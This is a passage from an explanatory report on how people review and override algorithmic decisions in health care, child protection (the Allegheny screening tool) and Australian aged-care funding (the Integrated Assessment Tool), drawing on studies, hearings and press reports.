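A health system that mainly wants to control spending would be less able to identify high-cost patients if its algorithm predicted chronic conditions instead of cost. In the researchers' experiments, the 3% of patients ranked highest by the algorithm accounted for 16.5% of all costs when it predicted cost, and 12.1% when it predicted chronic conditions.

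In 2019 the researchers were working with the manufacturer, without pay, to build such improvements into a future version. Algorithms of this general kind remain common. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Obermeyer estimates that they screen 100 million to 150 million people a year, though it is unclear from this estimate how many still use cost as a stand-in for illness. He also asks why no system exists to catch such faults before hospitals start using the software. A regulator has to approve new drugs, but no single body vets AI tools in American health care, and hospitals often have to validate them on their own.

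### Nurses and a model predicting hospital admissions

The doctors in the care-management programme knew their patients but added little to the score. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether emergency nurses could add anything to a model's predictions. At the end of triage, the first assessment after a patient arrives, 574 nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York answered yes or no to whether the patient would be admitted. The researchers compared the nurses' answers for 46,912 visits with the predictions of a model that used the patient's age, race, sex, vital signs, medical history and triage notes.

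The model estimates a probability of admission, so its results depend on how high that probability must be before it counts as a yes.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Share of actual admissions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% |
| Model, yes at 30% or more | 85.4% | 70.8% |
| Model, yes at 50% or more | 86.7% | 45.3% |
| Model at 50%, combined with the nurse's answer | 86.2% | Not reported |

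Accuracy is a poor guide here because about 81% of the patients were not admitted. Predicting that no patient would be admitted would have been almost as accurate as the nurses' predictions, but it would have missed every admission. At the 30% setting, which gives a more useful comparison, the model identified about 540 more admissions than the nurses did and raised about 1,200 fewer false alarms.

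Adding the nurses' answers lowered the model's accuracy from 86.7% to 86.2%, a difference of about 200 visits in 46,912. The combination therefore narrowly fails the test of doing better than the model alone.

This doesn't show that nurses would be poor reviewers of the model, because no nurse looked at its prediction and decided whether to override it. The nurses made their own predictions, and the researchers then combined them with the model's using a voting rule. The rule gave nurses' guesses the same weight as predictions they were nearly certain of. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a simple scoring tool overall, but better when they were confident. A hospital could test letting nurses overrule the model only when they are confident.

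The model predicts what doctors will do, which also limits what hospitals should use it for. That prediction is right for planning how many beds a hospital will need, but it would be a bad way to decide who should get one. If doctors wrongly sent some patients home, the model could learn to repeat the mistake and still score well, much as the care-management algorithm accurately predicted unequal spending.

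The hospitals did not use the predictions in patient care. The researchers did not check whether recording predictions changed how the nurses worked. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions* says the next step is to run the model during live care and measure whether patients spend less time waiting for beds.

### When a nurse disagrees with an alert

Once an alert affects care, a nurse's knowledge protects the patient only if the nurse can act on it. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described to Scientific American a case in which a nurse's ability to do so was in doubt. His account is one person's testimony, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case.

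According to Hart, an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

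An earlier account, Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), says the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the doctor stepped in. In each account, a nurse objected, a supervisor insisted on the protocol and a doctor changed the treatment. Hart believes the change averted a life-threatening complication, but nobody can know what the standard dose would have done.

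The alert may have been correct, since a dialysis patient can have sepsis. On Hart's account, the mistake was to treat it as an order for a fixed dose. Hart had examined the patient but lacked the authority to change the treatment, while the charge nurse had more authority but knew less about the patient. The error was caught because a doctor happened to be within earshot, and a hospital cannot rely on that.

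Hospitals used rigid protocols before AI. In a University of California article, an emergency nurse recalls a period when every patient went through a laborious sepsis protocol, whether or not they needed it. Alerts can also help. The American Medical Association reports on a study of a sepsis system that showed staff which factors had triggered each alert. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than when staff dismissed it, confirmed it later or never addressed it. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but staff may still have confirmed the most obvious cases fastest.

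False alarms make it harder to give each alert proper attention. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Mitchell's employer, Kaiser Permanente, told Scientific American that it rigorously tests its monitoring tools and leaves decisions to care teams.

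Nurses sometimes have more influence as a group. At UC Davis Health in California, the nurse and union representative Melissa Beebe used the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced a wearable sensor. Beebe says managers had few clear answers and the sensor's alerts were vague. After about a year, the hospital dropped the device because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe says nurses identified the sickest patients much faster than the sensor detected them. The hospital did not credit the union when explaining its decision, but it had tried the sensor alongside the old monitors, so it could compare them before relying on the sensor.

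National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, also wants nurses who disregard automated advice to be protected from discipline, according to Euronews. Such a rule would have let Hart refuse without fearing for his job, but he would still have needed someone with the authority to order a different treatment.

### Schedules that nobody can change

Software can also decide when nurses work. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with Susan, a fictional nurse who has asked not to work a particular shift. She spends a week looking for someone who can override the AI scheduling system, finds nobody and turns up for work. Wells and Park based her story on the experiences of several real nurses, so it illustrates a complaint but cannot show how common that complaint is or whether any one nurse experienced everything in the story.

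El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports that some of the nurses who took part in the research say scheduling software made them work six shifts in a row. The hospital company HCA Healthcare says more than 130 of its hospitals use the software, called Timpani. The nurses' claim does not establish how common such schedules are, or whether a manager at those hospitals could have changed them.

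If no manager can change a schedule, it is not under human control, even if hundreds of people can see that it is wrong. Formal rules place a similar restriction on Australian home-care assessors. In a hospital, a bad schedule can also weaken the review of other systems, because it determines how many nurses are available to check an alert and how tired they are.

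## Child-protection staff who overrode faulty risk scores

For more than a year, a software fault gave staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores for many families. The staff still investigated most of the high-risk reports whose scores were too low. They did better than the doctors who corrected little of the error in the care-management scores, and better than the many physicians in experiments who followed planted mistakes.

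### How the Allegheny tool works

Teachers, relatives and others call the hotline when they are worried about a child, and staff decide whether to investigate the family. An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, but failing to investigate when needed can leave a child in danger. State law requires an investigation when the caller alleges abuse, so staff have discretion mainly over reports of neglect and similar problems.

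Since August 2016, the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with these decisions. The first version drew on records of child-welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and mental health care. For each child, it estimated the chance of another report within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance of entering foster care within two years if it did. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score for any child in the report. A second version, introduced in 2018, dropped the prediction about new reports. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the score as estimating the probability of problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

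A call screener sees the score only after questioning the caller and searching the county's records. According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, the screener also makes a recommendation before running the tool, which would be a form of cognitive forcing. But Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, say screeners use the score to reach their recommendation. A supervisor then reads the report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision.

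If the foster-care score is 18 or higher, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. A supervisor can still decline to investigate, but must document the reason. Supervisors declined for 21% of the children with this flag.

The tool was still in use in October 2026, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it as "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment".

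### What staff did when the scores were wrong

When the tool fetched a family's records, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several past child-welfare cases could appear to have none. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that staff did not know about the fault, but they could look up the records themselves, which were correct.

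De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used corrected records to recalculate the score each report should have received. They then compared reports that had similar displayed scores but different correct scores. If staff had followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated these reports equally often.

| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
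|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 on screen, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports with a mandatory flag on screen | 66% |
| Reports with a mandatory flag on screen by mistake | 57% |

Staff were about twice as likely to investigate a family when the score was too low, and the investigations tended to support their judgement. Among investigated families in the 11–15 band, more than half of those whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

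Staff were less successful when scores were too high. They followed 57% of the mistaken flags, only nine percentage points below the rate for all flags. Below the highest scores, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones.

The same researchers later re-analysed the data with regression models. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, covered 10,946 reports, of which 53% had scores that were too low, 24% had scores that were too high and 22% had exactly the right score. Most of the errors were small. But the fault had removed the mandatory flag from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had one. Staff investigated about 77% of the reports that should have had a flag, whether or not it appeared. (The two papers selected reports somewhat differently, so their percentages do not match exactly.)

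Staff did take the tool into account, shifting their attention towards the families it scored as most at risk. Before it arrived, they investigated 65% of the reports that it would have flagged and 61% of the rest. Afterwards, the figures were 77% and 49%. Even reports that had lost their flag received more attention, probably because most still had fairly high scores.

Only 41 reports were mistakenly flagged. Staff investigated these more often than similar reports without a flag, which suggests that some mistaken flags led to errors of commission. But with so few reports, neither this difference nor the gap between 57% and 66% is reliable.

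The results are also hard to interpret because the fault was not random. It erased signs of past trouble, so it mostly lowered the scores of families with such a history. Fogliato and colleagues found that these families were more likely to need services than other families with the same corrected score. Staff may therefore have responded to obvious danger without suspecting that the score was wrong. If so, their response still protected the child, but the study measured how far staff relied on other evidence rather than how well they detected faulty scores. Calculating a true catch rate would also require knowing what happened in the families that staff decided not to investigate.

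### Whether staff reduced racial disparity

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff had done with what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. They assumed that the tool would select for investigation every child with a corrected score of 15 or more, the range it labels high risk. After the county sent them more accurate data, they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. Fogliato's team made a similar comparison, but let the tool select only as many reports as staff had investigated.

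| Share investigated, Black v white children | Tool alone | Staff with the tool | Staff before the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 71.0% v 51.0% | 61.8% v 52.8% | 52.5% v 41.2% |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 67.9% v 50.0% | 50.2% v 43.1% | 50.5% v 42.7% |
| Fogliato and colleagues* | 66% v 51% | 62% v 53% | 68% v 59% |

*Reports involving at least one Black child, compared with all other reports.

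In the original analysis, the gap between Black and white children was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 points for staff. With the corrected data, the gaps were 17.9 and 7.1 points. The tool's gap could be larger partly because following the tool alone would have led to many more investigations, covering about 59% of the Black and white children in the corrected data, compared with 47% for staff. Fogliato's comparison removes this effect, and the gap is still 15 points for the tool and 9 for staff.

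The last column suggests, however, that staff kept the tool from widening the gap but did little to narrow it. In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced and 7.1 afterwards, and Fogliato's team found no change. A narrower gap is also not necessarily fairer. If children in one group are in danger more often, equal rates of investigation could leave some of them unprotected, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

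### How staff judged the score

In July 2021, researchers interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and watched the screeners and two of the supervisors at work. One screener reviewed a report that a mother of four was using drugs and neglecting her children. The risk score was 11, which the screener considered low. The screener still recommended an investigation because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children in the home, a recent truancy report and serious dental problems. Any one or two of these would not have been enough.

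Staff also rejected high scores. In one case the score was 20, the maximum, and the family had used public mental health services more than 50 times. But the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in investigating the home. Kawakami and colleagues report another case in which the tool had counted a father's history against the family, although the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child.

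Many staff thought that the tool penalised families for having used public services. The county has records on poorer families who use these services, but not on families with the same problems who pay for private therapy. Black families in the county tend to have more of these records, so a screener who gives the records less weight will narrow the racial gap even without thinking about race. Cheng and colleagues consider this a likely explanation for their results. Some staff said they never looked at a family's race, but five screeners said they considered whether racial bias had led someone to make the report.

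The county had deliberately told staff little about how the tool worked because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. So staff experimented by betting on what a score would be and sometimes running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. These habits could help them spot a strange score. But the interviews took place more than three years after the decisions in the fault study, and by then staff were using the tool's second version, so they may have worked differently at the time of the faulty scores.

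### Which conditions made the difference

The evidence most strongly supports the role of independent information. Staff treated reports with the same displayed score very differently, so they must have used other evidence, from the call or the county's records. No study compared them with staff who lacked that evidence, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell which source mattered more.

Reviewers probably need more than access to the evidence to catch a faulty recommendation. The students in the cockpit experiment had accurate instruments but often failed to check them. The hotline's screeners had to question the caller and enter the details before the tool produced a score, so they could not skip the evidence. They also had time to consider it, since handling a call and writing the report takes 25 to 35 minutes on average.

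Another plausible explanation was that staff who had learned to assess families without a score were better at noticing when one was wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 screeners who had worked at the hotline before the tool was introduced with 16 who started afterwards and 49 temporary staff. The newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely, but the researchers found no evidence that experienced screeners were better at compensating for the fault. Any difference may have been obscured because supervisors made the final decision whoever had taken the call, and staff often discussed difficult cases with each other.

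Staff could correct scores only because they were free to disagree, but nobody tested how much freedom they needed. One hint is that the clearest signs of automation bias appeared where the mandatory flag made disagreement harder, although in only 41 reports.

The least certain explanation for the overrides is that staff saw something odd. The tool showed a number without the records behind it, so a missing case history would not have been obvious from the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing those records might have exposed the fault, but warn that it might also have made matters worse if staff had trusted the incorrect summary and stopped checking the original records.

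### What counts as a right decision

Whether staff corrected the tool depends on the definition of a correct decision. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children, and staff were correct for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say whether staff using the tool were more accurate than the tool alone.

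The county's own evaluators used a different standard of accuracy. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

Staff objected to judging their work by later reports or foster care placements. One screener handled a case in which divorced parents had reported each other three times without evidence, so another report would have reflected the divorce more than the child's safety. Foster care is also a poor measure of abuse, because some children enter it after a conflict with their parents. The county's own actions affect this measure too, since a family it investigates is more likely to lose a child to foster care than one it doesn't. Screeners said they looked for immediate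 dangers, such as an empty fridge or a parent on drugs, rather than trying to predict what would happen over the next two years.

The freedom to override can also introduce bias. Cheng and Chouldechova describe research on Kentucky judges who received an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial without bail money. The judges rejected such release more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The evidence from Allegheny conflicts. Fogliato's team found that, both before and after the tool arrived, staff were more likely to investigate reports about Black children even when the scores and types of allegation were similar. Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for more details of each case, and they attribute the difference to those details and to the fault in the scores.

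People may also reject a score because they have already made up their minds. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their judgment, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. Those criticisms are often fair, as the Allegheny cases show, but a caseworker who makes them every time will reject accurate scores as well as faulty ones.

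Risk scores can sometimes help staff correct their own errors. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

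## Australian home-care assessors barred from changing an algorithm's result

Australian home-care assessors have no authority to change the funding level that an algorithm sets for an older adult, even when they think it is clearly too low. Staff at the Allegheny hotline, by contrast, could reject a risk score they thought was wrong. The Australian assessors usually visit the person and can spend hours on an assessment, so they have the evidence and time that many reviewers lack.

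### How the tool sets a funding level

Support at Home pays for services that help older Australians stay in their homes. It began on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight funding levels for ongoing services, each with a quarterly budget. People who need more care get a higher level.

An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. An assessment delegate, who has not met the person, then checks the entries against the assessor's notes and signs the decision. No funding level takes effect without the delegate's signature, so the process formally has a human in the loop.

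The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the IAT's algorithm as "rules-based". It is not a trained model like the ones that read mammograms, and it does not learn from new cases. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers. The first identifies what the person can do, the second assesses how well existing help meets their needs, and the third adds "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others like it.

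The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, set out the first two layers. They do not include the third, which consists of regression equations (statistical formulas that weigh several factors at once). The department built the algorithm using data from about 22,000 assessments. The same answers will produce the same level until someone updates the formula.

Like a trained model, a fixed rule will sometimes set the wrong level for a patient even when every answer is accurate, because its designers cannot foresee every combination of illness and living conditions. The delegate can catch a mistake in the answers but cannot override the rule's result. For errors in the rule itself, the catch rate and the false override rate are therefore both zero, and review does not change the error rate.

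### How assessors lost the override

Officials told a Senate hearing that assessors could override the tool in its early trials, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. A larger trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments, and the department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it determine funding. The firm's opinion mainly concerned a tool for use alongside human funding decisions, and the firm did not examine whether the tool was good enough to replace the human decision-maker.

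The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* dates the ban to some time between May and 1 November 2025, which implies that assessors still expected to have an override in May. The department announced the limits in a new edition of the assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the programme began. Assessors could still use the override to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term help such as end-of-life care, but no longer to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

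The override button stayed in the software, along with the prompt to enter a reason. According to the department's papers, officials would monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the assessors' employers, at first in a "supportive and educational" way.

The department defended the ban on legal grounds, saying that the Rules set the criteria for each level and don't allow any level other than the one the tool produces. But the government can amend the Rules, so this explains why officials had to enforce the ban, not why the government wanted it.

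It is also unclear when the government decided to remove the override. The Medical Republic reports that ministers decided before the 2024–25 budget, which would mean they waited more than a year to tell assessors. But the official it quotes gave that date for the decision to use an algorithm, and said only that removing the override was a decision "made by government". Providers and consumer advocates had no say in the removal, according to evidence at a later Senate hearing reported by Aged Care Guide.

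At the first hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, if the delegate was the decision-maker but could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate provided "a point of check and balance within the assessment" by confirming that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. Atkinson also said that the algorithm does not use the notes assessors type into free-text boxes. The notes help the assessor write a support plan. An observation that fits none of the tool's questions can therefore affect how the person spends their funding, but not how much they receive.

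### Consistency against discretion

The government mainly argues that discretion was unfair. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs had received very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Around 20–25% of home-care packages were approved at level four, the highest of the old levels, but in some jurisdictions up to 60% were. Pugh also said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds.

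These figures are suggestive, but they do not measure how much assessors disagreed. Jurisdictions may differ in how old and ill their applicants are. Money can also go unspent because people cannot find a provider with staff to send. A better test would be to have two assessors independently assess the same people and count how often they chose different levels.

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, bases his argument on equal treatment. "The rules have to be the same for everyone," he said on 4 June in the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He described the interview with the older person as the subjective part of the process and the application of the rules as the objective part.

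By Rae's own description, the tool cannot remove all inconsistency, because assessors still decide what to enter. If two assessors judge the same woman's memory differently, the algorithm may give her two different levels, even though it applies the same rules to both sets of answers. About 24% of assessments take place by phone, so the assessor cannot see how the person moves around the kitchen.

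The rule can also treat two people identically when their needs differ. Motor neurone disease (MND) often disables people within months, so someone who can still walk today may need far more help by the time the funding arrives. In June 2026, Rae announced temporary priority access for people with MND and said he was not satisfied with how the tool set priorities. This kind of exception still applies the same rules to everyone, but it helps only people whose condition the government has already noticed. Someone with an unusual combination of three common illnesses would have to wait for another rule.

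When the department defended the tool by pointing to the assessor's role in filling it in, the independent MP Monique Ryan replied that the assessor's input might be right and the output "entirely wrong". The department had expected this objection from assessors. For the launch, it prepared an answer to the question of how anyone would know that the algorithm was correct once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. In that answer, the department cited the 22,000 assessments behind the algorithm and promised regular monitoring.

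Experts writing in Aged Care Insite consider that evidence inadequate. They point out that the IAT contains 11 clinical tools, each with its own error rate, and argue that the errors compound. The errors may compound, but those in different directions can cancel out, and assessors use only the tools that a case requires. The experts' more serious criticism is that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to need. Without such a study, an algorithm could give consistent results and still underfund a whole group of people, much as the American care-management algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients.

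Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of a panel that advises the government on aged care, likens the IAT to Robodebt. Robodebt was an earlier automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from Australian welfare recipients. The two are more alike in their lack of human correction than in their harm. Robodebt was unlawful, whereas the ban on overriding the IAT follows from the law.

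Limited money gives the government a better argument than equal rules do. An assessor sees one client's needs but not those of the next person in the queue, so a generous assessor may help one client at another's expense. Doctors choosing patients for extra care in the American programme faced the same difficulty. Assessors who could change the algorithm's result would probably do so mostly to raise levels, so spending could rise even if every change were justified.

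In a 2026 submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program*, the Inspector-General of Aged Care accepts that the tool is meant to make assessments consistent but believes that it also serves to ration care and limit spending. Rae denied that savings were the reason for using the algorithm. Both may be right, since a government can adopt a rule for fairness and then find that it also holds down costs.

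Settling the dispute about errors with the review formula requires knowing how many wrong results delegates would correct and how many right ones they would wrongly change. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule gives the wrong level to 5% of people, and delegates with an override would correct half of those cases. Out of 100,000 assessments, they would correct 2,500, so the override would reduce errors as long as they wrongly changed fewer than 2,500 of the other 95,000 results, or about 2.6%. The real figures are unknown, and officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged a result. If the department kept a record of the overrides in its trials, an independent panel could reassess those cases and see whether the assessor or the algorithm had been closer.

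A ban is also an extreme way to limit discretion. The department could instead allow overrides only with written reasons and a second signature, and publish how often each assessment organisation used them. An organisation that raised levels far more often than others with similar clients would then stand out.

### One couple's care hours

In the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (24 March 2026), the presenter described the experience of Gaynor, whose husband Graham has motor neurone disease. He had been getting 14 hours of care a week. Gaynor could not lift him alone, and the hours covered getting him in and out of bed every day. After an assessment with the new tool, the couple's hours fell to nine and a half a week, and on some days he could not get up.

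Rae said he was distressed to hear this and offered to look into it, but he doubted that the algorithm had caused it. Under the programme's rules, a new assessment cannot reduce a person's existing budget. The presenter then suggested that the budget might have stayed the same while prices rose, so it bought fewer hours. If so, the algorithm did not cut Graham's funding, though it may still have failed to raise it as his illness progressed. An assessor who could override the algorithm could have asked for a higher level immediately.

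### What the review figures can show

When the presenter asked how many complaints the government had received, Rae gave the number of formal requests for review. There had been about 800 out of 180,000 assessments since November, or less than half of one per cent. The table adds figures from the Senate hearing, Aged Care Guide, and the politician David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, which reports numbers that officials had confirmed.

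| Period | Requests for review | Reviews finished | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25, the last full year of the old system | 170 | Not given | Not given |
| From 1 November 2025, as told to the Senate hearing | About 800 | 181 | 24 |
| First five months from 1 November 2025 | 989 | Not given | Not given |
| Later count, while the override bill was before the Senate | Not given | 541 | 132 |

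Requests rose sharply. The department counts more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If the figures are comparable, fewer than one in 1,000 assessments led to a request that year, compared with about one in 200 afterwards. The rise cannot be attributed to the missing override alone, because the programme, the funding levels and the law all changed at the same time, and the press told people they could complain.

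The true error rate could be well above the half of one per cent, or below it. To get a review, a person has to suspect that the level is wrong, know that they can ask for one, and send a written request within 28 days. Many applicants are frail or have dementia, and they may have no relative to help. Someone who received too high a level has no reason to complain. But some people who ask for a review will have received the right level.

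The outcomes of the reviews are just as hard to interpret. Finished reviews had changed the decision in 13% of cases at the time of the hearing and 24% in the later count, but the 541 finished reviews in the later count include 215 that people withdrew and 102 that had no legal standing. Reviewers upheld 92 of the remaining 224 decisions and changed 132, or 59%. That high rate covers only people who pursued a review to the end, so it is weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands who never asked for one.

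Even the 59% may mostly reflect errors in the assessment answers rather than in the algorithm's rule. In the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2 July 2026), Rae said the existing review was the right way to deal with problems in the clinical assessment, and he proposed a new route for people whose needs the tool did not capture. This suggests that reviewers mainly correct the answers and then apply the same rule again. If so, the figures are almost no guide to how often the rule itself is wrong.

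### Correcting a decision before or after it takes effect

A review can take up to 90 days. In March, the presenter told Rae that some people would be dead before a review finished. Rae answered that people could also ask for a new assessment, since the median wait had fallen to under a month. But a new assessment would put the person's answers through the same rule, so it would help only if their condition had changed or the first assessor had made a mistake.

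An assessor's override before the decision takes effect would not depend on the older person taking any action. The assessor has just been in the home, knows what the tool failed to ask, and can act for someone who would never write to the department. The Inspector-General similarly says that the Support at Home complaints process puts an undue burden on older people, especially those who are vulnerable or have experienced trauma. She argues that a rights-based system should not wait for people to complain after they have been harmed.

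Appeals are still necessary when assessors can override the algorithm, because an assessor who has misjudged someone is unlikely to override their own judgement. A reviewer who was not involved can catch that mistake. Assessors' overrides are a safeguard against the algorithm's own errors, but Australia had removed them without making appeals able to correct those errors instead.

### Attempts to restore human judgement

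In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people.

The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. HelloCare (2026) reported in June that the bill would let assessors change a result they judged inaccurate, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek a reassessment. According to the campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate passed the bill but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's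 *APA welcomes Senate commitment to end automated decision-making in aged care* reports that the Senate also backed a Greens motion calling for the government to abolish the tool.

The department made a smaller change. From 29 June, delegates could send an assessment back for correction and compare the original result with the new one, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Previously, the software locked each assessment once the assessor finished it, even if somebody later found a mistake. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a "potential workaround" that spared the department from admitting a problem.

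The change should help with data-entry errors, but assessors still cannot change the algorithm's result. It could also tempt them to adjust the answers until the level looks right. Allegheny County did not tell its staff how their tool worked because it feared they would do this. Adjusted answers would be worse than open overrides because they would hide the disagreement and corrupt the data the department needs to improve the algorithm.

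Around the start of July, the government announced that it would change the law to allow human intervention when a funding level or priority category was clearly incorrect. The provider association Ageing Australia welcomed the plan. Rae said on 2 July that a delegate who accepted the answers but thought the level failed to meet the person's needs could refer the case to the department's secretary, its most senior official, who would decide. He expected few such cases, but conceded that the interviewer had a fair point in saying he could not know this before settling what would trigger a referral. He also accepted that these cases would take longer.

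This plan would spare the older person from having to appeal. But the assessor who visited the home would still lack the authority to change the result, much like the Nevada nurse who had examined a patient and could not change her treatment. The assessor would have to persuade a delegate, who would have to persuade the secretary.

On 26 October the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt. One concerned review, plain-language explanations and public access to algorithms. The other called for a body to audit automated decisions.

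In the Ombudsman's view, the tool was a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official was partly right, because anyone with the equations could trace a result, but the Rules did not include the equations in the third layer. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

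The department defended its testing by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which had led to changes in the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that both the tool and the law had changed since then. The inquiry criticised how the department ran the system and what it told people. It did not test the clinical accuracy of the results and gives no error rate, so it leaves open whether the algorithm is more accurate than the assessors it overrules.

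The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department noted this recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has ordered an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

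In November, a Senate committee went further and recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). This would return the final say to the people who carry out the assessments, whereas the January route would leave it with the department. The committee's interim report also called for an immediate change to the law and blamed flawed automated scoring for severe delays in care, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

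## Insurance doctors signing off algorithmic denials

Doctors who work for American health insurers can reject a denial that software has prepared, a power the Australian assessors lost. In many cases the insurer needs their signature to refuse payment. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that some doctors at the insurer Cigna signed tens of thousands of these denials a month.

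An American insurer can refuse to pay at three points. Before treatment, a doctor or hospital may have to request approval, known as prior authorisation. During a long stay in a facility, the insurer may check whether the patient still needs to be there. After treatment, it decides whether to pay the bill.

Some refusals are administrative, such as when a code is missing or the policy excludes the service. Others depend on medical necessity, which roughly means the patient's condition calls for the service under accepted standards of care. The exact test varies. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient.

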